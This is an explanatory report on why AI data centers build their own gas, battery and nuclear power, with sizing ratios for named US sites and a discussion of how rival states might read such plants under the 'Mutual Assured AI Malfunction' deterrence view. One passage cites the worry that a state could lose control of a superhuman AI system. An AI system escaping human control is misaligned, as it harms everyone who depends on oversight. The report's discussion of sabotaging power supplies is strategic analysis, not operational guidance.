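# On-site power at AI data centers and how rival states may read it

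## Why AI data centers build their own power and why rivals might care

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. The largest campuses draw a gigawatt (GW) or more. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Until about 2024, nearly all data centers bought their electricity from the public grid and kept generators only for emergencies. Many developers now plan to generate their own. Most of the plants they are building burn natural gas, but some developers have also signed deals with existing nuclear stations or with designers of small modular reactors (SMRs). SMRs would produce up to about 300 MW each and be built largely in factories. No data center runs on one yet.

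AI data centers build their own power mainly because a grid connection takes years. But a site that can run without the grid can also keep training a model, at least for a while, after someone cuts the grid off. A government that fears another country's AI program may wonder whether the owner of a data center built a gas plant beside it to save time or to prepare for a blockade or an attack. Few published works seem to treat on-site power as a message between states, so analysts of the strategic side mostly have to apply general deterrence theory to new facts. The commercial side is far better documented, although many of the numbers come from firms that sell industry data.

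### How a site can connect to the grid

An electricity meter sits where a site's wires meet the grid's and measures the electricity that passes between them. Power stations, lines and substations on the public side are "in front of the meter". Generators and batteries on the customer's side are "behind the meter", and a gas plant there can feed a data center directly. People in the industry use "behind the meter" almost interchangeably with "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located", which causes much confusion. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) sort sites into four arrangements by what the connection allows.

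A grid-supplied site takes all its electricity from the grid and starts its own generators only in an outage. A grid-parallel site can draw on the grid and its own power plant at once. An export-only site runs on its own plant and may sell the surplus, but cannot import power for its computers. An off-grid site has no operating connection to the grid.

"Grid-parallel" covers very different cases. Holbrook and colleagues give three examples for a data center that needs 1,000 MW, and simple subtraction gives what each would have left if the grid went dead:

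| Arrangement | Own generation | Import limit | Supply left without the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | Whatever the backup can carry |
| Grid-parallel, mostly grid | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| Grid-parallel, mostly own plant, large connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Full load |
| Grid-parallel, mostly own plant, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | Full load |
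| Export-only | At least full load | None | Full load |
| Off-grid | At least full load | None | Full load |

The last column assumes that the plant still has fuel and keeps running when the site disconnects from the grid. Even then, the size of a grid connection is a poor indicator of a site's independence. Two of the grid-parallel sites each have the right to import 1,000 MW. Without the grid, one would keep all its computers running, while the other would lose three-quarters of its supply.

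The generators at an export-only site still turn in step with every other machine on the regional network, so a disturbance elsewhere on the network reaches them too. To avoid this, the site has to island, which means opening the breaker at its boundary and running on its own generators. A connected site can island and later reconnect. While islanded, it has to produce two things it otherwise gets from the network: the spinning mass that steadies its frequency, and the surge of current that lets a breaker detect a short circuit.

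Co-location means putting a data center beside a power station that supplies it directly, whether or not the station also serves the public. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved such a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. The data center can still lose this supply in a crisis. Holbrook and colleagues report that, under both Texas deals approved by that month, the data center must cut its consumption or switch to backup within 30 minutes of an order from the state's grid operator, and the plant must return its full output to the grid in the same time.

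Many plants will also change roles over time. Bridge power is on-site generation that runs a site until its grid connection arrives, and then becomes backup or is removed. In El Paso, Meta plans to run a data center off-grid on 366 MW of gas generators for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect the plant to its network. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect most on-site plants to be bridges of this kind, though they note that Meta plans never to connect one Ohio campus to the regional grid. Some bridges may become permanent. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that once a plant is running, its owner may find it cheaper to keep it going. Other developers plan to use their own plant as the main supply and a later grid connection as backup.

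### What a year of waiting costs

A new grid connection in northern Virginia, the densest data center region in the United States, can take up to seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 study from the market-intelligence firm Cleanview. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the upper end at a decade. In Ohio, the utility AEP signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection had asked for about 226 GW by late 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024.

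Grid connections take time because planners have to study each request and may need to order transformers or build new lines. Generation is also short, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that by 2027 the US grid will have no firm capacity to spare after covering its own peak demand and required reserves. They also describe utilities that promise a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty. Most on-site plants are scheduled for 2027 or 2028, while grid connection dates are slipping toward 2030. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in one year.

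How much a delay costs depends on what the data center's owner sells. Thomas estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year. His example is a September 2025 contract in which Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, which works out to $11.6 million per megawatt per year to rent the machines. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that companies charging customers to use a finished model earn up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year. A power plant for a gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion, which is five or six months of the lower revenue or less than three weeks of the higher.

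Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) give a more conservative estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They estimate how much a delay reduces a data center's value over its whole life. The loss is smaller than a year's income because a late site still earns most of its revenue, only later. In their model, a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100 MW data center in the United States by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million. They call their conclusions tentative, and 100 MW is small by current standards. But if the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-year delay costs a gigawatt site about $5.5 billion, slightly more than the cost of the power plant that would avoid the delay.

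Developers can also accept a supply that fails more often than the grid would. A training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume after an interruption, so the loss from a short outage is tolerable. Given these figures, a company with no thought of war would still want the plant, so a rival who sees turbines beside a data center is seeing what ordinary business would have produced anyway.

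### How much of it exists

Press totals tend to combine plants that are running with plants that have only been announced. In June 2026 Thomas found 59 US data centers that planned about 90 GW of their own generation. Four projects were producing power, about 2 GW in total, and three-quarters of that belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at its two Colossus campuses around Memphis.

Reported capacity has grown quickly since then. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. By late November, Newsroom America reports, Cleanview had counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, while announced plans totaled more than 115 GW. The construction figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.1 GW Cleanview counted in June. Between those counts,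 the firm rebuilt its tracker to record the status of every generating unit, so part of the increase probably comes from the change in method.

Other trackers use different criteria. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, uses permits, news reports and company announcements to track on-site gas projects at all data centers, including those that do no AI work. In March 2026, it found 2 GW operating worldwide and about 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November, the worldwide project pipeline had reached 181 GW, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counts all US gas capacity in development that is meant to power data centers directly, but not plants already running,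 as Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. SemiAnalysis counts binding equipment orders rather than announcements.

| Count | Planned, all stages | Ordered | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, US, June 2026 | about 90 GW, of which 32.5 GW had permits | not counted | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Cleanview in Newsroom America, US, November 2026 | over 115 GW | not counted | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
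| BloombergNEF in EconoTimes, US share, November 2026 | 165 GW | not counted | not given | not given |
| Martos, US, August 2026 | 189 GW | not counted | 16.9 GW | left out |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | left out | 75 GW | not given | about 3 GW of computers by the end of 2026 |

The SemiAnalysis operating figure measures IT capacity, the power the computers alone draw. Site load is larger because it includes cooling, and a plant usually has spare generators as well. The figures of 3 GW for computers and 4.9 GW for generators may therefore well describe much the same fleet.

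The early stages of a project are weak evidence that it will get built. Holbrook and colleagues found a Texas developer who got a permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks for a $900 fee. Even a firm order doesn't guarantee that the equipment will be used at the planned site, and a resale market for turbines from failed projects has begun to form. In July, BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56 percent of the 124 GW it was tracking. A foreign analyst who took the announcements at face value would think the United States had more than twenty times as much on-site power as it has running.

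Sites with no grid connection are even rarer. Latitude Media's article on the July forecast, *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*, named Colossus 2 as the only one built by then. BloombergNEF expected most data centers to have a grid connection. In September, however, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was about to start up an off-grid campus in Texas with 1.4 GW of IT capacity.

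### Why a rival might worry

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. In the best-known version of this view, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state on its way to AI far beyond human ability would threaten every other state, because it could then dominate them or might lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it finished, and that prospect should deter states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

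Their list of possible measures escalates from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes. They mention both cyberattacks and physical attacks on the power plants that serve a data center. Power supply is an attractive target because blacking out a distant substation stops the computers without touching the data center, and perhaps without a physical attack at all.

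If a site can island, meaning run without the grid, an attacker can't shut it down by cutting its grid power. The attacker has to go after the on-site plant, its fuel or the computers themselves. Hackers might still get into the plant's controls, and someone could cut the pipeline that supplies a gas plant. Physical attack is also a real danger, as the Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 showed. But the owner has removed one of the milder options, and a rival could ask why. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar concern about data centers hardened against attack. They think rumors of such sites could be enough to make other states fear a bid for dominance. Extending that concern to a gas plant is an inference by analogy, and the plant might not cause the same alarm.

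A rival would most fear a breakout, a dash to a decisive AI capability that aims to finish before anyone can stop it. Arms-control specialists use the word for a state that races from a civilian nuclear program to a bomb. On-site power matters to a breakout only if it lasts long enough to finish the work, so a site that loses power a week before the end of a long training run has gained little.

How much a rival should conclude from a power plant also depends on whether anyone intended it as a message. A signal is an act meant to make others draw a conclusion, such as a public promise that a site will never run without the grid. Observers can also learn from indicators, which are facts they can observe whether or not anyone meant them to, such as a row of turbines in a satellite photograph. Signals are easy to fake when the sender gives up nothing by sending them. Indicators are usually harder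 to fake, but they can have several explanations.

Nearly all the plants now being built seem to be indicators only. Companies ordered them to save time, and no government chose them as a message. A foreign analyst might learn from a photograph that a site could run without the grid, but could infer very little about why the owner wanted the plant, because the commercial case for it is so strong. To learn more about the owner's motive, the analyst would have to look for something that a company in a hurry would not have paid for.

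## How large an on-site gas plant has to be for ordinary reasons

Most commercial on-site plants can generate more power than their data centers need at peak, because machines break and need servicing. The size of the surplus depends a good deal on which machines the developer managed to buy. A very large surplus might also mean that the owner expects to lose part of the plant. An analyst can measure the surplus with the installed-to-load ratio, which is on-site generating capacity divided by peak site load, including cooling. A plant with a ratio of 1.0 has no spare capacity.

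### The machines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines. Industrial turbines are designed for fixed sites and start more slowly. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car engine, but an 11 MW model can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust of a large gas turbine to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same fuel.

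*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares these machines for use at data centers. The table combines its figures with newer unit sizes from Holbrook and colleagues, and gives fuel use in British thermal units (Btu). A kilowatt-hour of electricity equals 3,412 Btu, so a machine that burns 6,824 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour turns half the fuel's energy into electricity.

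| Machine | Size of one unit | Cold start to full output | Btu per kWh | Lead time in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | 5–10 minutes | about 8,500–10,200 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | about 20 minutes | about 8,500–10,200 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | about 10 minutes | about 8,500 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | not published | 6,000–7,000 | not given; weeks to install |
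| Large combined-cycle plant | about 400 MW per gas turbine | 30 minutes or more | under 5,700 at best | turbine in 2028 or 2029, plus about 2 years to build |

The fuel figures for turbines and engines are estimates. The turbine range is based on Pandey and colleagues, who put the best combined-cycle plants above 60 percent efficiency and 50 to 80 percent more efficient than a turbine running alone. The engine figure is based on a gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe, in which 150 million cubic feet a day would run about 750 MW of engines.

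Developers would choose a combined-cycle plant if fuel were the only consideration, but few can wait for one. Pandey and colleagues found that the deal tends to go to a supplier that is still taking orders and can give a believable delivery date, regardless of its machines' other qualities. The queue for turbines has grown since then. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026 the first free factory slots were past 2030, and new orders had shifted toward reciprocating engines, which utilities seldom compete for. They also found that one buyer had paid 16 percent over the fixed price, or 46 percent with all costs included, to take over someone else's turbine slot.

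The shortage produces some unusual plants. In July 2026 Enchanted Rock, which supplies half-megawatt engines, applied to install 3,428 of them near Midland, Texas. According to Oil and Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026), they would supply 1,543 MW of bridge power to an unnamed customer. The customer more likely chose small engines because they were what it could get than to make the plant hard to disable. A military planner might still like the design, since destroying a few engines would barely reduce the plant's output.

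### Spares, maintenance and heat

The US grid has been available about 99.93 percent of the time over the past decade, or roughly six hours of outage a year. It is this reliable because it has thousands of generators that back each other up. An off-grid plant has to have its own backup. Vendors recommend at least an "N+1" design, in which N units can carry the full load and one extra replaces a unit that fails. Many propose "N+1+1", which adds a second spare because one unit may already be down for maintenance when another fails.

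Pandey and colleagues work through two designs for a site that needs 200 MW. One uses aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW each. Seven of them, running at about 95 percent of full output, produce the 200 MW. An eighth starts if one of the seven fails, and a ninth replaces whichever turbine is being serviced. The nine turbines total 270 MW, so the ratio of installed capacity to demand is 1.35.

The other design uses 11 MW engines. Nineteen of these at full output would make 209 MW, so a minimal N+1+1 plant would need 21 engines, or 231 MW. The published design has 26, for a total of 286 MW and a ratio of 1.43. In normal operation, 23 engines run at about 80 percent of full output. If one fails, the other 22 increase their output slightly to cover for it, and three more engines are available as spares or for maintenance. So more than half of the surplus comes from running the engines below full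 output, which lowers maintenance costs.

Hot weather increases the number of turbines a site needs. Makers rate turbines at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and hotter air is thinner, so the same machine produces less on a summer afternoon. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, a July 2026 study of the reliability of on-site plants, puts the loss at 5 to 10 percent for every 18 degrees above that temperature. At 113 degrees, an aeroderivative fleet would produce about a quarter less than its rated output. Each 30 MW turbine would then deliver 22.5 MW, and the 200 MW site would need nine turbines to carry the load and eleven with the two spares. Their rated capacity would total 330 MW, or 1.65 times the site's load. Pandey and colleagues likewise expect ten or eleven turbines in the American Southwest. Reciprocating engines lose less output in the heat.

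Unit size matters even more. Suppose a developer wanted to supply 1,000 MW with 400 MW turbines. Three would meet the load, and two spares would bring the total to 2,000 MW, twice what the site needs. Developers usually try to avoid that expense by backing up the big turbines with smaller machines, batteries or a grid connection. But such a plant could have a ratio of 2 without any military purpose.

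### Meta's plants in Ohio

Meta's Socrates South plant in New Albany, Ohio, follows the same logic with a more varied mix of equipment. The state's siting board authorized a 200 MW plant with no physical connection to the grid, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). Pandey and colleagues list what the builder, the pipeline company Williams, is installing there: three turbines of 23 MW, nine of 16.5 MW, three of 14.3 MW and fifteen engines of 3.1 MW. Together they can produce about 306 MW, or 1.53 times the authorized 200 MW. Some of the turbines run steadily, and if one or two trip, the engines start quickly to replace the lost output.

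An engineer with a free choice would not pick four different models, each with its own spare parts and service schedule. Pandey and colleagues take the mixture as a sign that Williams put speed first. The exact total is uncertain because Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project*, which relies on permit documents, lists two of the 23 MW turbines instead of three. That would lower the total to about 285 MW and the ratio to 1.42.

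A sister plant, Socrates the Younger, was approved in June 2026. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) gives its size as 250 MW, plus 116 MW of batteries to handle changes in demand and unplanned outages. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) gives 340 MW of generation for it. If 340 MW is the combined rating of all the generators, the ratio of that rating to the 250 MW size is 1.36.

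### Shackelford County

Comparing the headline capacity of an on-site gas plant with the power its computers need can make the plant's surplus look larger than it is. At OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, VoltaGrid is building the power plant and supplying about 2.3 GW of gas engines for 1.4 GW of computers, a ratio of 1.64.

Most of the engine capacity beyond the 1.4 GW of IT capacity is for cooling. Pandey and colleagues explain that developers in Texas typically provide 1.4 to 1.5 times as much power as the computers draw, largely so that the cooling can keep up in the worst heat. That puts peak site load between 1.96 and 2.1 GW. With 2.3 GW of engines, the installed-to-load ratio is only 1.10 to 1.17, which leaves less for redundancy than in either of the 200 MW designs.

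Elon Musk described a similar rule in an early 2026 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Elon Musk*. For xAI's site in Memphis, he added 40 percent to the equipment's power requirement to cover cooling in the hottest hour of the year, then another 20 to 25 percent because some generators are always out for service. Multiplied together, these margins give 1.68 to 1.75 times the equipment's requirement.

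The figures for Shackelford have since changed. ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025) described an early permit for 210 engines, 197 for primary power and 13 for backup. On November 19, 2026, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). The earlier permit covered less than half of the campus's needs, so the increase from 709 MW doesn't mean that the design more than tripled.

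The gap between 2.3 GW and 2.58 GW is harder to explain, but it may come mostly from different ratings for the same engines. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, a profile of the campus, traces the 2.3 GW to an order for 92 blocks of 25 MW each. It lists the permitted fleet as up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW and up to 370 larger ones of 4.80 MW. Holbrook and colleagues rate the larger model at 4.25 MW, which would put the permitted fleet at about 2.38 GW. The different ratings don't explain why they count more than five hundred of the larger engines when the permit allows 370. Even if VoltaGrid installs the full 2,582 MW, the ratio rises only to between 1.23 and 1.32.

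The site will also have diesel generators for a "black start", which means restarting a plant that has lost all power. A plant with no grid connection has nothing else to restart from, so the generators need not mean the site is preparing for an attack, though they could be read that way. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a document from the state's environmental regulator, describes the diesels as the means of starting the first engine after a blackout in one block of the plant.

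### Why the load swings and what a site needs to ride it out

Spare engines cover failures that last for hours or days. A training site also has to cope with changes in load that take a fraction of a second. Tens of thousands of chips work in step on one model, so they all draw full power during heavy calculation and less when they stop to exchange results. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes dips of a few milliseconds within each batch of data. The load can also drop to nearly nothing while the system saves its progress, and network trouble can leave the chips idle for a few seconds. Meta, training its Llama 3 model on a cluster that used only about 30 MW, reported instant swings on the order of tens of megawatts.

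Fossil-fuel generators can typically change their output by 5 to 50 MW per minute, which is far too slow to follow sudden changes in load. A sudden drop in load speeds up the spinning generators and raises the frequency of the current, and a sudden jump does the opposite. On a public grid, thousands of heavy machines absorb the change together. An islanded plant may have only a few dozen, and if the frequency strays too far, breakers trip and the site loses power. Occam Edge cites modeling by the equipment maker Vertiv in which load changes had to stay near 1 percent per second, because faster changes would trigger the generators' fault protection.

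Engineers can fill the dips in power demand by having the chips do useless calculations, but at a gigawatt site the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year. They can instead install extra equipment between the generators and the computers. A flywheel is a heavy spinning wheel that stores energy and can release it for 5 to 30 seconds. A synchronous condenser is essentially a generator that spins as a motor with nothing attached. It steadies voltage and adds a few seconds of inertia. Batteries can follow the load as fast as it changes and typically supply full output for two to four hours.

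Batteries are poor at supplying the surge of current that an island's breakers need to trip during a short circuit. Engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their normal current, while a battery's electronics limit it to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. Holbrook and colleagues warn that a site powered only through such electronics may be unable to clear its own short circuits, which is one reason to keep condensers or running engines alongside the batteries.

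xAI learned about load swings the hard way at Colossus 1, the Memphis campus that it started on mobile turbines and truck-mounted engines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Oscillations like these can match the rate at which a turbine's shaft naturally twists back and forth, so each swing adds to the last. They were wearing out the shafts. In response, xAI installed a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. COMPASS's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from a University of Texas research consortium, describes the same danger to generators near other data centers.

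Large batteries are now routine. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for data centers, said in July 2026 that its clients' batteries can supply, on average, half as much power as their gas generators. If a foreign analyst saw a field of batteries beside a gas plant, they would be there to protect turbine shafts and to supply power during the minutes a spare generator takes to start. At Socrates the Younger, the batteries could supply less than half of the plant's 250 MW, and probably for only a few hours.

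### Training sites that build less

Training runs can tolerate short outages, and large ones stop often anyway. Occam Edge cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly all from hardware or software faults. Automated recovery still kept the run doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. An occasional power failure would add little to the time already lost to these faults.

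Pandey and colleagues report that xAI in Memphis and the developer Crusoe in Abilene, Texas, therefore left out the diesel backup and much of the usual surplus. At Abilene, Crusoe registered twelve turbines in 2024. In January 2025 it cut the number to ten and raised the expected running time of one turbine model from 5,880 hours a year to 8,760, which is every hour of the year.

Crusoe's newer Abilene campus for Microsoft also seems to have little spare capacity. Occam Edge puts its generation at 900 MW and its computers at 672 MW, a ratio of 1.34 before counting cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 20 percent, site load is about 806 MW and the ratio falls to 1.12. If they add 40 percent, as at Shackelford, the plant would fall slightly short of the site's peak load. Holbrook and colleagues see a wider trend toward designs with less redundancy.

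A small surplus is not necessarily reassuring, because a site with few spare generators might keep training through interruptions that a company serving customers could not accept. A large surplus is slightly better grounds for suspicion, since training needs fewer spares and a large surplus would be somewhat odd at a site that only trained models. But many owners expect to serve customers from the same buildings later, and customers expect reliability.

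### The commercial range

The table puts the cases on one scale. For the Ohio plants, it uses the output that regulators approved as the load, which may differ from the data centers' peak demand.

| Plant | Installed capacity | Peak site load | Installed-to-load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe for Microsoft, Abilene | 900 MW | about 806–941 MW | 0.96–1.12 |
| Shackelford, engines on order | 2,300 MW | about 1,960–2,100 MW | 1.10–1.17 |
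| Shackelford, full permit | 2,582 MW | about 1,960–2,100 MW | 1.23–1.32 |
| Nine 30 MW turbines | 270 MW | 200 MW | 1.35 |
| Socrates the Younger | 340 MW | 250 MW | 1.36 |
| Twenty-six 11 MW engines | 286 MW | 200 MW | 1.43 |
| Socrates South | 285–306 MW | 200 MW | 1.42–1.53 |
| Eleven 30 MW turbines in extreme heat | 330 MW | 200 MW | 1.65 |

Reliability alone explains a plant with about 1.1 to 1.5 times the capacity the site needs, or up to about 1.65 times for turbines in a very hot place. Very large turbines could raise the ratio to 2. These limits are rough because they rest on a handful of plants and two textbook designs. An analyst who knows only the IT capacity would calculate a much higher ratio for the same plant. If the site needs 1.5 times its IT capacity once cooling is included, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear to be 2.25.

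A site can also temporarily go far above the range. In July 2026, Occam Edge found sixty rented turbines totaling 1.445 GW at xAI's Colossus 2, while a permanent plant of 41 turbines totaling 1.24 GW was under construction around them. If all of them stood there at once, a satellite photograph would show about 2.7 GW of turbines for a load of roughly 1 GW, because the rented turbines hadn't left yet. A site can also have excess capacity when engines arrive before the buildings they are meant to supply.

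An ordinary commercial site may also be able to run without the grid. Power Online's *Vistra, Diamondback Energy, And Helix Digital Infrastructure Announce Partnership*, dated December 2, 2026, describes an AI campus in West Texas with 486 MW of modular gas generation and added storage. The campus would run off-grid until it gets a grid connection of up to 800 MW, perhaps in 2029. Surplus generators and batteries alone are therefore weak evidence of a military purpose. A ratio well above 2 at a finished site with small engines and no rental fleet would be harder to explain commercially. Even then, the extra engines would not show that the owner could keep the site running for long after a pipeline was cut, because they add no fuel.

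## What nuclear plants and small reactors add, and what they still need from the grid

A reactor core holds a year or more of fuel, so nobody can stop a nuclear plant by closing a pipeline. This is an advantage for a data center that has to run without the grid. But most of the nuclear deals that technology companies have signed would not power a data center during a blackout. They are contracts for electricity delivered over the public grid, and the large reactors that supply it normally shut down when the grid fails.

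### What the companies have bought

A technology company can connect a data center directly to an existing nuclear plant. It can also keep the data center on the grid and sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output, or help pay for a reactor that hasn't been built yet. Headlines about nuclear-powered data centers often don't distinguish between these deals.

The best-known direct connection was at Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear station in Pennsylvania. In 2024 its majority owner, Talen Energy, sold Amazon the neighboring data center campus and agreed to supply it directly from the plant. Federal regulators refused later that year to let the plant increase this direct supply, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Under a deal revised in June 2025, Amazon is to buy up to 1,920 MW, which the local utility, PPL,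 delivers over the grid. POWER Magazine reported that the existing 300 MW direct supply would last only until a refueling outage in spring 2026.

The refueled reactor returned to the grid in early May, according to Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Neither Talen nor Amazon seems to have announced the changeover to grid power. If it went to plan, probably no American data center still takes its power directly from a reactor. In August Talen Energy (2026) told investors that a grid-connected site is more reliable and cheaper than any behind-the-meter supply. Talen has a financial interest in this claim because it earns its money from grid contracts, but Amazon did accept the new arrangement.

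Most of the other large deals are also for power delivered over the grid. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the Crane plant, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which its owner, Constellation, is restarting. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) puts the restart in the second half of 2027. Dallas Innovates' *Meta Strikes Deal with Irving's Vistra to Purchase Nuclear Power* reports that Meta's contracts with the power company Vistra begin in late 2026 and grow until 2034. Two newer deals pay for uprates, which are improvements that raise an existing reactor's output. Patel's *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (2026) describes the larger one, and Constellation (2026) announced the other.

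| Buyer | Station | Amount | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | up to 1,920 MW | begun, still growing |
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania | about 835 MW | after the 2027 restart |
| Meta | three Vistra stations | 2,609 MW | late 2026, full amount in 2034 |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 890 MW of new output | as the uprates finish |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 190 MW of new output | as the uprate finishes |

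These contracts total about 6.4 GW, more than twenty times what Susquehanna supplied directly. They set who pays whom, but the electricity mixes with everyone else's on the grid, so a data center that loses its grid connection loses its "nuclear" power too.

Comanche Peak, in Texas, is harder to classify because a purchase agreement alone doesn't show which side of the meter the computers will be on. Vistra agreed to sell 1,200 MW from the plant for 20 years, with deliveries starting in late 2027 and reaching the full amount by 2032, according to the American Public Power Association. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* names Amazon as the buyer. Even a direct connection might not give Amazon an assured supply, since Texas regulators have required co-located plants to return their output to the grid when ordered.

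### The small reactors on order

No small modular reactor powers a data center today, and the earliest target in the agreements with Google, Amazon and Meta is 2030. Commitments vary widely, with some companies paying for early work on a known site, while the newest agreement only commits its partners to look into a site.

| Project | Planned size | Permits and construction | First power |
|---|---|---|---|
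| Google and Kairos Power, Tennessee | 50 MW first, 500 MW by 2035 across several sites | Construction permit in November 2024; needs a separate operating license | 2030 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Washington State | 320 MW first, up to 960 MW | Construction planned to start by 2030 | 2030s |
| Amazon, X-energy and the utility AEP, Indiana | 960 MW | Partners exploring a former coal site | No firm date |
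| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | up to 1,200 MW | Site studies due to begin in 2026 | 2030 at the earliest |
| Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW first | Early development | 2032 at the earliest |

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, will buy the output of Google's first reactor and deliver it over the grid; the reactor won't connect to a Google data center. Walton (2026) reports in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* that Amazon would buy power from an Indiana plant under a long contract that covers the cost of building and running it, but only if the partners decide to go ahead. Meta has gone further with Oklo, a reactor developer that has bought more than 200 acres in Pike County, Ohio. According to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, Meta is paying toward early equipment orders and development.

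Licensing could delay all of these dates. In 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, rejected Oklo's first license application, for a plant in Idaho, because the application lacked information. TerraPower is further along. NRC staff finished their safety review of its first plant, in Wyoming, in December 2025, but that plant is meant to serve a utility's customers.

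Fuel may be a tighter limit than licensing. All four designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, while ordinary reactors use less than 5 percent. For years only Russia sold this fuel commercially. The first American plant to make it, also in Pike County, had produced roughly 900 kilograms by mid-2025. One TerraPower reactor needs many tonnes to start, so a developer could finish a reactor on time and then have to wait for fuel.

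Developers also want grid connections for these plants. Oklo applied to connect a 750 MW project in Virginia, which combines nuclear with other technology, to the PJM Interconnection grid. PJM covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In August 2026, PJM dropped the project from its current round of studies. Howland (2026), in *PJM drops Oklo advanced nuclear project from interconnection study cycle*, reports that PJM told Oklo it had never shown that the plant could ride through a sudden fall in grid voltage. Oklo appealed to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, and lost. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*, reports that Oklo expected a delay of at least 18 months.

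### Why a large reactor can't carry a site alone

A nuclear plant draws power from the grid as well as supplying it. It needs electricity for pumps, valves, instruments and control rooms. The NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988) cites the agency's General Design Criterion 17, which requires a plant to have both an on-site and an off-site power system for equipment important to safety. The on-site system is mostly diesel generators and batteries.

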